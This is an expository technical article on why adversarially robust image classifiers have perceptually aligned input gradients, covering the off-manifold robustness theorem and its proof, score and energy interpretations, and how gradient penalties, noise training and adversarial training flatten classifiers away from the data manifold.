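# Why robust classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients: off-manifold robustness, score functions and energy models

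## What robust classifiers' gradients look like, and what needs explaining

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "frog". Its input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one score with respect to each pixel. A large entry means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The vector has the same shape as the image, so it can be drawn as a picture. Researchers have drawn such pictures since about 2010 to try to see which parts of an image a network relies on.

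Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradients of a network trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, pick out the right region only roughly, with bright pixels scattered seemingly at random over the rest of the image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted gradients for both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier err. On handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and a reduced version of ImageNet, the ordinary networks' gradients showed no coherent pattern, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would call relevant.

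This was a side result in a paper mainly about how robustness reduces accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues called the experiments exploratory. They also noted that Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen gradients that looked more meaningful to people in digit and character classifiers, which were trained with a penalty on the size of the gradient and without adversarial examples.

### Three phenomena under one name

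All this is usually called perceptually aligned gradients, a term that covers at least three observations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) was the first paper to list them separately.

As just described, a robust network's gradient at a given image highlights relevant features. The gradient can also be used to change the image's pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. This makes the image grainy with an ordinary network, but with a robust one, parts of the chosen class appear. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used this effect to build a set of image-editing tools in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. Finally, averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of an image gives a sharper map than the raw gradient does. With Gaussian noise, that average is the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose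 output is the original classifier's output averaged over noise added to the input (randomized smoothing).

Papers differ in which of these they call perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used the name for images made by following the gradient, and showed that smoothed networks could also produce them. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, defined it as a property of the gradients themselves, but still tested for it by following the gradients because they knew of no agreed way to measure it. They noted that countless directions would make an image look more like a given class.

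A gradient map describes how the classifier behaves very close to a real photograph, while following the gradient takes the image far from where it started. Kaur and colleagues let images move by a Euclidean distance of up to 40, with pixels scaled between 0 and 1, whereas Tsipras and colleagues had trained their reduced-ImageNet network against Euclidean perturbations of at most 1. A theory could therefore be right about gradients near real images without explaining those 40 units away. Much of the practical interest is also in these larger changes. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), for example, describes training a classifier adversarially so that its gradients can steer an image generator towards a class.

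### Logit gradients and loss gradients

"The gradient" is ambiguous in another way, because a classifier has more than one output to differentiate. The network first computes a raw number $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss $\ell_i = -\log p_i$ for the correct class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, distinguished the logit gradient $\nabla f_i$ from the loss gradient $\nabla \ell_i$. Differentiating the loss shows how the two relate:

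$$\nabla \ell_i = \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j - \nabla f_i .$$

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class of a two-pixel image a probability of 0.9, and the logit gradients are (3, 1) for the correct class and (1, 1) for the other. The loss gradient is then 0.9 × (3, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 1) − (3, 1) = (−0.2, 0). The second pixel raises both logits equally, so it has no effect on the decision and its entry in the loss gradient is zero, although it appears in both logit gradients. More generally, Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily but leaves every probability, and so every loss gradient, unchanged.

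Papers differ in which gradients they visualize. Tsipras and colleagues showed gradients of the loss, Smilkov and colleagues showed gradients of a class score, and Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju showed gradients taken before the softmax. This may be part of why the literature disagrees even about ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret sought to explain why the gradients of standard models are "highly structured", which is close to the opposite of what Tsipras and colleagues reported. Display choices also contribute. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels can leave a map almost black unless their values are capped, and that taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. These differences don't undermine the contrast between ordinary and robust networks, since Tsipras and colleagues processed both in the same way, but they are a reason to be wary of calling ordinary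 networks' gradients "noise".

### Four ways to train for robustness

Four training objectives recur in the experiments. All start from the cross-entropy loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ on an image $x$ with label $y$ and make the classifier less sensitive to small changes in $x$.

The best known is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it:

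$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation allowed. The inner maximum has no closed form, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back into the allowed ball if it has left. An ordinary training step on the perturbed image then updates the weights. The ball can be Euclidean ($\ell_2$), which limits the total length of the perturbation, or $\ell_\infty$, which limits the change to each pixel separately.

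A gradient-norm penalty dispenses with the search and charges the network for the squared length of its gradient:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2 .$$

Some authors penalise the loss gradient instead, among them Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*.

A smoothness penalty compares the outputs on an image and on a noisy copy, where the noise $\eta$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel:

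$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_\eta \|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|^2 .$$

Noise training simply classifies the noisy copy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta \, \ell(f(x+\eta), y) .$$

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju call this last objective randomized smoothing, a term that elsewhere means averaging the outputs of a trained network. The objective and the averaging are usually used together, but either can be used alone.

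For small perturbations, the objectives all penalise large gradients, directly or indirectly. If we replace the function by its linear approximation, with gradient $g$, the smoothness term for a single output becomes $\lambda\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, a gradient-norm penalty. In adversarial training, the worst perturbation in a Euclidean ball raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the loss gradient. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the increase is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. Noise training is also known to regularise the gradient implicitly, as Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) recall in *Staying on the Manifold*.

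### Manifold, score and energy

Theories of aligned gradients describe where images lie in pixel space in one of two languages, geometry or probability.

The geometric one assumes that natural images lie near a surface, called the data manifold, whose dimension is much lower than that of the surrounding space. Most combinations of pixel values look like random noise rather than photographs. At a point $x$ on the manifold, the tangent directions run along the surface and the normal directions are perpendicular to it. The tangent projection matrix $P_x$ keeps the part of a vector that runs along the surface, and $I - P_x$ keeps the normal part.

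If images have two pixels that are always equally bright, the manifold is the diagonal line. Projecting a vector onto that line replaces both entries with their average, so a gradient of (3, 1) splits into a tangent part (2, 2) and a normal part (1, −1). The tangent part accounts for 8 of the gradient's squared length of 10. The manifold of real images has to be estimated. For CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. This gave a tangent space of 128 dimensions. A vector pointing in a random direction would on average have about 4% (128/3,072) of its squared length in that space.

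Images have a probability density $p(x)$, or $p(x \mid y)$ within class $y$. The score is the gradient of the log-density, either $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ for all data (unconditional) or $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$ for one class (class-conditional). It points in the direction that most quickly makes an image more typical. The density can also be written in terms of an energy $E(x)$, which is lower for more typical images, as $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. Nobody can compute $Z$ for realistic images, but the score doesn't require it. Since $Z$ does not depend on $x$, its gradient is zero and the score is $-\nabla_x E(x)$.

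If the images of a class scattered evenly around an average image $\mu$ with variance $s^2$, the energy would be $\|x-\mu\|^2/2s^2$ and the score would be $(\mu - x)/s^2$, an arrow from the image towards the average. Real classes are distributed very differently. Also, data lying exactly on a thin surface have no ordinary density in pixel space, so researchers usually blur the data with a little Gaussian noise and work with the score of the blurred distribution.

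### Why the structure is surprising

None of the four objectives includes a term for perception, density or manifolds. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) still presented the finding as surprising in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, because adversarial training guards against worst-case perturbations and has no explicit goal for the structure of the gradient.

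The difficulty is that robust training acts on a gradient's length, while pictures of gradients show only its direction. The gradient-norm penalty depends on length alone, so it would not change if the gradient were rotated from the outline of a dog to pure static. Gaussian noise and the Euclidean ball are also the same in every direction. Yet researchers rescale gradients before drawing them, which removes the length and keeps the direction.

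The $\ell_\infty$ ball is a partial exception, because it is not round. Its penalty is 7$\varepsilon$ for a loss gradient of (3, 4) and 5$\varepsilon$ for one of (5, 0), though both have length 5. So $\ell_\infty$ training favors gradients concentrated on few pixels, but the penalty doesn't depend on which pixels those are or on where photographs lie.

Tsipras and colleagues tentatively suggested that robust training brings networks closer to human vision by making them insensitive to small pixel changes, which people also ignore. This explains why the gradients are small, but not obviously why they have the shape they do, since a network could become less sensitive by the same factor in every direction and keep an equally noisy gradient at a smaller scale. Something else must determine the gradient's direction, presumably the classification loss, which involves real images, or the network's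 architecture.

Training a network to have aligned gradients can also make it more robust. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) trained networks only on unaltered images while pushing their gradients to resemble those of a robust teacher. In some cases, the networks came close to the robustness of adversarial training. But because the teacher was robust, it was unclear exactly what the students had inherited. Ganz and colleagues removed that doubt by taking their target directions from other sources, such as the direction between an image and the average of another class, or a diffusion model (a generator that works by removing noise). Their networks also became substantially more robust. Aligned gradients are therefore hard to dismiss as a mere by-product of one training method.

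### Five accounts

Five explanations are on offer, and they did not start from the same observation.

Etmann and colleagues use the margin to explain why the gradient maps of robust networks resemble the input image. The margin is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the classifier changes its decision, and in a linear classifier it grows as the image and the gradient line up.

Srinivas and Fleuret began with the structure they saw in ordinary networks' gradient maps. They interpreted each logit as a log-density up to a constant, which makes the logit's gradient a score, and proposed that gradients look more sensible the more this implicit density resembles the true one. At the end of their argument, they conjectured that this explanation extends to adversarial training.

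The energy account, proposed by Zhu and colleagues in 2021, seeks to explain why robust classifiers can generate images. It treats adversarial training as fitting an energy function, so following the gradient lowers the energy and makes the image more likely.

A separate explanation for noise training addresses why smoothed models have sharper gradient maps. To classify noisy images well, a network must implicitly compare denoisers, functions that return the expected clean image given a noisy one. Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, derived a gradient-alignment result for training with Gaussian noise and connected it to the images Kaur and colleagues made.

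Flatness off the data manifold is the most ambitious of the five explanations, since Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju meant it to cover all three phenomena. They argue that a robust classifier's output changes less under perturbations normal to the manifold than under perturbations in general, which forces its gradient to lie along the manifold. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, had already suggested that adversarial training confines loss gradients closer to the image manifold. People who use robust networks now cite off-manifold flatness as the explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, cites it to justify its choice of network. But Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju said they had no rigorous theory of why robust training produces the flatness.

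The newest theory is narrower and concerns the sparsity of gradients. Lunk and colleagues proved, for networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training, that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations favour sparse gradients, with most entries at or near zero. In their experiments, $\ell_2$ training did not increase sparsity by the measure they used. But $\ell_2$-trained networks also have perceptually aligned gradients, so sparsity can be only part of what people recognise in these pictures.

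## Why flatness off the data manifold puts gradients along it

The off-manifold account rests on a theorem about a single output $f$ of a classifier at an image $x$ on the data manifold. If $f$ barely changes when $x$ moves at right angles to the manifold, its gradient at $x$ must point almost entirely along the manifold, because a direction in which $f$ doesn't change contributes nothing to the gradient. Srinivas and colleagues expressed this intuition as an equality between two numbers.

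### Two definitions

One number describes how the output responds to noise. Let $u$ be Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel, and let $u_{\text{off}} = (I - P_x)u$ be its normal part. The function is $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust at $x$ if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \le \rho_1 .$$

The other number describes the gradient, $g = \nabla_x f(x)$. The function has $\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned gradients if

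$$\frac{\|g - P_x g\|^2}{\|g\|^2} \le \rho_2 .$$

The left side of the second inequality is the off-manifold fraction $\rho$, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in normal directions. It is 0 when the gradient runs along the manifold and 1 when it is perpendicular. Srinivas and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that as $\sigma$ goes to zero, a function meets one definition exactly when it meets the other, with $\rho_1 = \rho_2$.

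### The proof

The gradient $g$ is the sum of its tangent and normal parts, so $g - P_x g = (I-P_x)g$ is its normal part. The numerator of $\rho$ is the squared length of this part.

The next step rewrites squared lengths as averages over noise. The noise in different pixels is independent, so $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top] = \sigma^2 I$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,(g^\top u)^2 = g^\top\, \mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\, g = \sigma^2 \|g\|^2 .$$

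The same works for the normal part of the noise. Projection matrices are symmetric, so $g^\top u_{\text{off}} = g^\top (I-P_x)u = \big((I-P_x)g\big)^\top u$. Putting $(I-P_x)g$ in place of $g$ in the equation above gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,(g^\top u_{\text{off}})^2 = \sigma^2 \|(I-P_x)g\|^2 .$$

Dividing this equation by the previous one cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(g^\top u_{\text{off}})^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(g^\top u)^2} .$$

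This is the noise ratio with $g^\top u$ in place of $f(x+u)-f(x)$. By a first-order Taylor expansion, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ equals $g^\top u$ plus terms of order $\|u\|^2$. For a smooth function, squaring and averaging this difference gives $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$ plus corrections of order $\sigma^4$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ leaves corrections of order $\sigma^2$, which vanish as the noise shrinks. As long as the gradient is not zero, the noise ratio therefore equals $\rho$ in this limit, and any bound on one is a bound on the other.

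Suppose the tangent part of a gradient has length 4 and the normal part has length 2. The squared length is 16 + 4 = 20, so $\rho$ = 4/20 = 0.2. With $\sigma$ = 0.01, the expected squared change in the output from the full noise is 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002. The normal part of the noise accounts for 0.0004 of this, again a fifth, and the tangent part accounts for the other 0.0016. The ratio of off-manifold to on-manifold change is thus 0.25, which is $\rho/(1-\rho)$.

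The theorem holds for any differentiable output, whether logit, probability or loss, but $\rho$ can differ between them, so whether a classifier's gradient "lies on the manifold" can depend on which output one differentiates. The two-class example in the previous section had logit gradients (3, 1) and (1, 1) and a loss gradient of (−0.2, 0). If the images lie on the diagonal line where both pixels are equally bright, the off-manifold fractions are 0.2 and 0 for the logits and 0.5 for the loss.

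### What counts as a low value

A gradient pointing in a random direction has, on average, an equal share of its squared length along each of $d$ perpendicular axes. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions, we can choose the axes so that $d-k$ of them are normal to it, so the chance level of $\rho$ is $(d-k)/d$. For the estimated CIFAR-10 tangent spaces, where $k$ = 128 and $d$ = 3,072, this is about 0.96.

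The baseline matters because the definition of off-manifold robustness is easy to satisfy. In the small-noise limit, the ratio can't exceed 1, and any function whose gradient has some tangent part is at least slightly more robust to the normal part of the noise than to all of it, so only the size of the ratio is informative.

The experiments also used a different comparison from the definition. Srinivas and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images by the same length in tangent and in normal directions. For small perturbations, the expected squared change off the manifold divided by that on it is then

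$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{k}{d-k},$$

which is 1 for a gradient at the chance level. With $\rho$ = 0.9 it is 9/23, or about 0.39. The network would look much flatter off the manifold than on it, although nine tenths of its gradient's squared length would still be off the manifold. Equal-length tests can show that $\rho$ is below chance, but that is a much weaker finding than a gradient lying mostly along the manifold.

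Direct measurements suggest this gap is real. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used a generative network to make 1,024-pixel images of digits that lie on a exactly known 10-dimensional manifold. They divided the length of the gradient's tangent part by its full length, a ratio that equals $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ and would be about $\sqrt{k/d}$ by chance, here 0.1. The ratio averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. These averages correspond to $\rho$ of roughly 0.90 and 0.54, against a chance level of 0.99. Adversarial training moved the gradients much closer to the manifold's tangent directions, but about half of their squared length remained off the manifold.

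For ordinary networks on larger images, the gradients' alignment with the manifold can be close to chance. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to loss gradients at generated faces and found them only slightly better aligned with the generator's manifold than random vectors.

### When the noise is not small

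The proof needs noise so weak that the function is effectively linear across it. With stronger noise, two kinds of curvature come in.

One is the curvature of the classifier. Let $t$ be a step along the manifold and $n$ a step away from it, and take $f = 4t + 2n + 2n^2$. At the starting point the gradient has the same parts as before, 4 and 2, so $\rho$ is 0.2. The noise ratio is $(1+3\sigma^2)/(5+3\sigma^2)$, which is 0.205 at $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.30 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$. At the two larger noise levels, the function is therefore much less flat off the manifold than we would expect from its gradient.

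The noise ratio can also understate the off-manifold part of the gradient. The function $4t + 0.01\sin(200n)$ again has a gradient with a part of 4 along the manifold and 2 off it. But the ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01, so at $\sigma$ = 0.1 the noise ratio is below 0.001. A network like this would be almost perfectly robust to noise of that size in the normal direction, yet its gradient map would still have an off-manifold component. Robustness at a visible noise level therefore doesn't guarantee a tangent gradient unless something also rules out fine ripples.

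In pixel space there are thousands of normal directions in which curvature can build up. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, a quadratic function has an expected squared change of

$$\sigma^2\|g\|^2 + \sigma^4\Big(\tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(H^2) + \tfrac14 (\operatorname{tr} H)^2\Big),$$

and both traces sum over every direction. So noise that is weak in each pixel may still be too strong for the theorem.

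Robust training seems to reduce this curvature, which helps the theory. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) estimated the second derivatives of the loss at 100 test images and found that briefly retraining a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples sharply reduced the curvature. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of their logits are zero at almost every point, but only within a tiny region around it. The researchers therefore measured curvature over a finite step. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) directly measured the error of the first-order Taylor expansion and found that the loss became more linear as adversarial training used more steps to search for each perturbation.

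Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared the gradient with the direction in which the loss curves most. The cosine between them rose from 0.43 to 0.90 with the retraining, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. If a robust network's gradient lies largely along the manifold, its sharpest curvature probably does too, which would leave less curvature in normal directions to make the theorem's linear approximation inaccurate. The approximation is thus most accurate for robust networks, whose gradients need explaining, and the theorem is harder to apply to ordinary ones.

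The manifold's curvature is the other complication, because a step along the tangent plane gradually leaves a curved surface. The reach, $\tau$, limits how quickly this happens. It is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) computes the reach with a formula which implies that an image on the manifold at distance $r$ from $x$ lies at most $r^2/2\tau$ from the tangent plane at $x$. On a circle of radius 1, which has a reach of 1, a point 0.1 from $x$ lies only 0.005 from the tangent at $x$, but a point at distance 1 lies 0.5 from it.

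Noise normal to the manifold and longer than the reach can also carry an image close to a different part of the manifold, perhaps one with another label, where a good classifier should change its prediction. Srinivas and colleagues mentioned this problem and argued that a less curved manifold allows more noise. But the reach also depends on the distance between parts of the manifold. Two flat, parallel sheets 0.2 apart have no curvature, and their reach is 0.1.

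Srinivas and colleagues expected image manifolds to be "quite smooth". They cited *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017), which found surprisingly little curvature in manifolds that generative networks had learned from faces and house numbers. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the theorem's range depends on how much the tangent plane turns, and Shao and colleagues measured intrinsic curvature, which concerns distances within the surface. They warned that a surface can be flat in this sense without being straight. For example, a rolled-up sheet of paper has zero intrinsic curvature, but its tangent plane turns all the way around.

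Tangent planes may not even exist. Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2011), in *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds*, pointed out that images with sharp edges form a surface that is not differentiable. If a black disc on a white background shifts by a small distance $s$, the pixels that change fill a strip with an area proportional to $s$. The Euclidean distance between the two images then grows like $\sqrt{s}$, much faster than $s$ when $s$ is small, so no straight line approximates the path. Blurring restores a tangent plane but removes fine detail. Real photographs have finite resolution and some blur, so this doesn't refute the theory, but the tangent space of an image depends on the scale at which one looks. Koulakis and Seibold add that we usually can't observe the curvature or reach of realistic data. The theorem therefore gives no usable limit on the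 noise.

If a function is exactly constant along every normal direction, its gradient at a noisy image lies in the tangent space of the nearest clean image. *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026) sets out this result, which holds however far the noisy image is from the manifold, provided that the nearest clean image remains unique. For example, if a function depends only on the angle around a circle of radius 1, its gradient at radius 1.5 still points along the circle and is two thirds as long as it is at radius 1. On manifolds with more dimensions, the gradient can also rotate within the tangent space. Real networks are at best approximately flat along normal directions, but the result suggests how their gradients could stay informative at noisy images.

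### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The proof uses no facts about training, labels or photographs. Flatness in normal directions and a gradient with no normal part are two descriptions of the same property of a function, so neither can cause the other. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* therefore overstates the theorem by presenting it as a mechanism that "explains why" robust models' gradients follow the manifold. If there is a mechanism, it lies in whatever makes training produce the flatness.

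The theorem makes the original puzzle more precise. To lower $\rho$, robust training has to shrink the gradient's normal part by a larger factor than its tangent part, and a theory has to explain why it would. In the example with tangent part 4 and normal part 2, shrinking only the normal part tenfold lowers $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.04/16.04, or about 0.0025.

Accurate classification alone does not guarantee that a network's gradient lies along the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues constructed problems in which a two-layer network makes no errors on test data, but its gradient lies along the manifold for at least 49% of images and is perpendicular to it for at least another 49%.

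The link to human perception is a further hypothesis. The proof works for any projection matrix, so $\rho_1$ would still equal $\rho_2$ if 128 random directions replaced the tangent space, but a gradient confined to those directions would look like static. If people recognise something in a tangent gradient, it must be because the manifold's directions are the ways in which real images vary.

Even when $\rho$ = 0, the gradient may be unrelated to the class, because a 128-dimensional tangent space contains many directions that have nothing to do with it. For example, if a network's output depended only on the brightness of the sky behind a bird, its gradient could be exactly tangent to the manifold and still be unrelated to the bird. Bordt and colleagues made a similar point with random tangent vectors, which look structured but have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. They concluded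 that tangency is necessary for a meaningful gradient but not sufficient. Srinivas and colleagues proposed a stricter condition: gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on a "signal manifold", which leaves out the distractor, the part of the image that is independent of the label. Unlike the theorem, this claim could be false, and a gradient confined to the bird that still looked meaningless to people would be evidence against it.

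## How robust training makes a classifier flat off the data manifold

The robust objectives penalise sensitivity in every direction, but the off-manifold account holds only if they flatten a classifier mainly in normal directions. The usual explanation is that the classification loss counteracts the penalty only in tangent directions. Real images differ from one another only along the manifold, so a classifier must keep some tangent gradient to tell classes apart. A normal gradient doesn't help with this, so the penalty can remove it without increasing the classification loss. This is easy to prove for a linear model but much harder for a realistic network.

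### Robust objectives as penalties on gradient size

To first order, the smoothness penalty is a gradient-norm penalty. Noise training is a less obvious case because the noise enters through the classification loss. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked it out, starting with squared error. For one output $f$ with gradient $g$, a target $y$ and Gaussian noise $\eta$ of variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel, expanding $f$ to second order and averaging over the noise gives

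$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big(f(x+\eta)-y\big)^2 \approx \tfrac12\big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big(\|g\|^2 + \big(f(x)-y\big)\operatorname{tr}H\Big),$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives. The term with $H$ can be negative, which would make it a strange penalty, but Bishop showed that it drops out. The function with the lowest squared error returns the average target for each input, and weak noise shifts this function only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. At the minimum, $f(x)-y$ therefore averages to something of order $\sigma^2$, and the whole term is of order $\sigma^4$. That leaves the ordinary error plus $\sigma^2\|g\|^2/2$. The argument needs weak noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the average target.

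With cross-entropy, the penalty also depends on how confident the classifier is. For two classes, with a single logit $f$ and predicted probability $p$, Bishop's result becomes $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\|\nabla f\|^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ = 0.99, so weak noise penalizes the gradient only slightly at images the network already classifies confidently.

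Adversarial training penalises the length of the loss gradient without squaring it. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that training on an equal mix of clean images and small worst-case Euclidean perturbations adds $\varepsilon/2$ times this length to the ordinary loss. They traced the penalty back to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Higher-order terms could in principle outweigh this one for perturbations of a realistic size, but in their experiments they mostly didn't, and a plain gradient penalty helped protect networks even against attacks that take many steps.

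The penalty pulls the gradient straight towards zero, whether or not the length is squared. Suppose training could adjust a gradient directly, and that its tangent part is 4 and its normal part is 2. The squared length decreases fastest if the two parts shrink at rates of 8 and 4, and the plain length if they shrink at rates of 0.89 and 0.45. In both cases the rates have the same 2 to 1 ratio as the parts themselves, so $\rho$ stays at 0.2.

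### What fitting the labels adds

Srinivas and colleagues therefore considered the penalty together with the loss. The tangent and normal parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so the squared length splits into two terms:

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\|P_x g\|^2 + \lambda\|(I-P_x)g\|^2 .$$

The classification loss depends on $f$ only at the training images, which lie on the manifold. Shrinking the tangent part of the gradient makes the output vary less from image to image, which raises the loss beyond some point. Shrinking the normal part changes the output only where there are no images, so it doesn't raise the loss. The best compromise therefore keeps some of the tangent part and none of the normal part.

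The argument also implies that making a network less sensitive along the manifold should eventually reduce accuracy, and Srinivas and colleagues reported this pattern in their CIFAR-10 networks. An exact analysis of linear classifiers by Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, agrees with the general idea. It lets the number of pixels and the number of examples grow in proportion, and finds that adversarial training can defend some directions without loss of accuracy. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) extends this kind of analysis from the end point of training to its course, deriving exact dynamics under stochastic gradient descent.

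The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model's tangent and normal behaviour can be adjusted separately, because in a real network the same weights produce both.

### A model with two weights

In a linear example, each image has a tangent coordinate $t$ and a normal coordinate $n$. The training images have $t = \pm 1$ and $n = 0$, and the label $y$ equals $t$. The model is $f = at + bn$, so its gradient is $(a, b)$ everywhere. Its average squared error is $(a-1)^2$, which doesn't depend on $b$. If both weights start at 0.5, ordinary gradient descent takes $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ at 0.5, which gives $\rho = b^2/(a^2 + b^2) = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$.

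We now add the penalty $\lambda(a^2+b^2)$ with $\lambda$ = 0.1 and take steps of size 0.1. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $2\lambda b = 0.2b$, so every step multiplies $b$ by 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. After 200 steps, $b$ has fallen to under 2% of its initial value, or about 0.009. The penalty also shrinks $a$, but the error term pushes it back towards 1, so it settles at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The off-manifold fraction is then roughly 0.0001.

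Noise training with $\sigma^2$ = 0.1 has the same effect here, because the expansion of a linear function has no higher-order terms. Adversarial training also flattens the classifier in the normal direction. The worst perturbation of an image lowers the output if the label is 1 and raises it if the label is −1. If $b$ is positive, this gives images labelled 1 a negative $n$ and images labelled −1 a positive $n$. Clean images contain no information about normal directions, but in the perturbed data $n$ is related to the label with the opposite sign to $b$, so each training step pushes $b$ towards zero.

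The same reasoning covers linear models with any number of pixels. A training step on clean images changes the weights only by multiples of those images, so any part of the weights outside the images' span can only decay. A penalty can therefore make the gradient tangent, but it doesn't necessarily remove everything unrelated to the class. Srinivas and colleagues argued that the model also gives zero weight to any input coordinate uncorrelated with the label, but that isn't true in general. If one pixel equals the label plus some noise and another equals that noise alone, the second is uncorrelated with the label, yet the best linear model subtracts it from the first.

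### Networks with a hidden layer

The stranded normal weight survives in a simple neural network, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their network is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i \max(w_i^\top x,\, 0),$$

and it learns to separate two classes of data lying on a flat subspace, with $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions normal to it. Only the hidden weights $w_i$ train. They start at random Gaussian values with variance $1/d$, while each output weight $u_i$ stays fixed at $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$.

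As in the linear model, training never changes the normal part of any $w_i$. If $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active at an image ($w_i^\top x \ge 0$), then with high probability the normal part of the gradient has length at least $\sqrt{k\ell/2md}$. For CIFAR-10 with a 128-dimensional manifold, $d$ = 3,072 and $\ell$ = 2,944, so with half the neurons active the bound is about 0.49, however long training lasts. To first order, a step of length 2 along the normal part of the gradient would change the output by about 1. This step is small compared with an image whose pixel values are around 1, which has length about 55.

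Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single direction normal to the subspace can flip the prediction for any image on it. This proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which limits the network to eight hidden neurons with the CIFAR-10 numbers. They regard the condition as a limitation of their technique, and the bound on the gradient doesn't need it. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved a similar result, also for two-layer networks. They showed that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space does no harm on clean data, but makes a normally trained network more vulnerable off the manifold.

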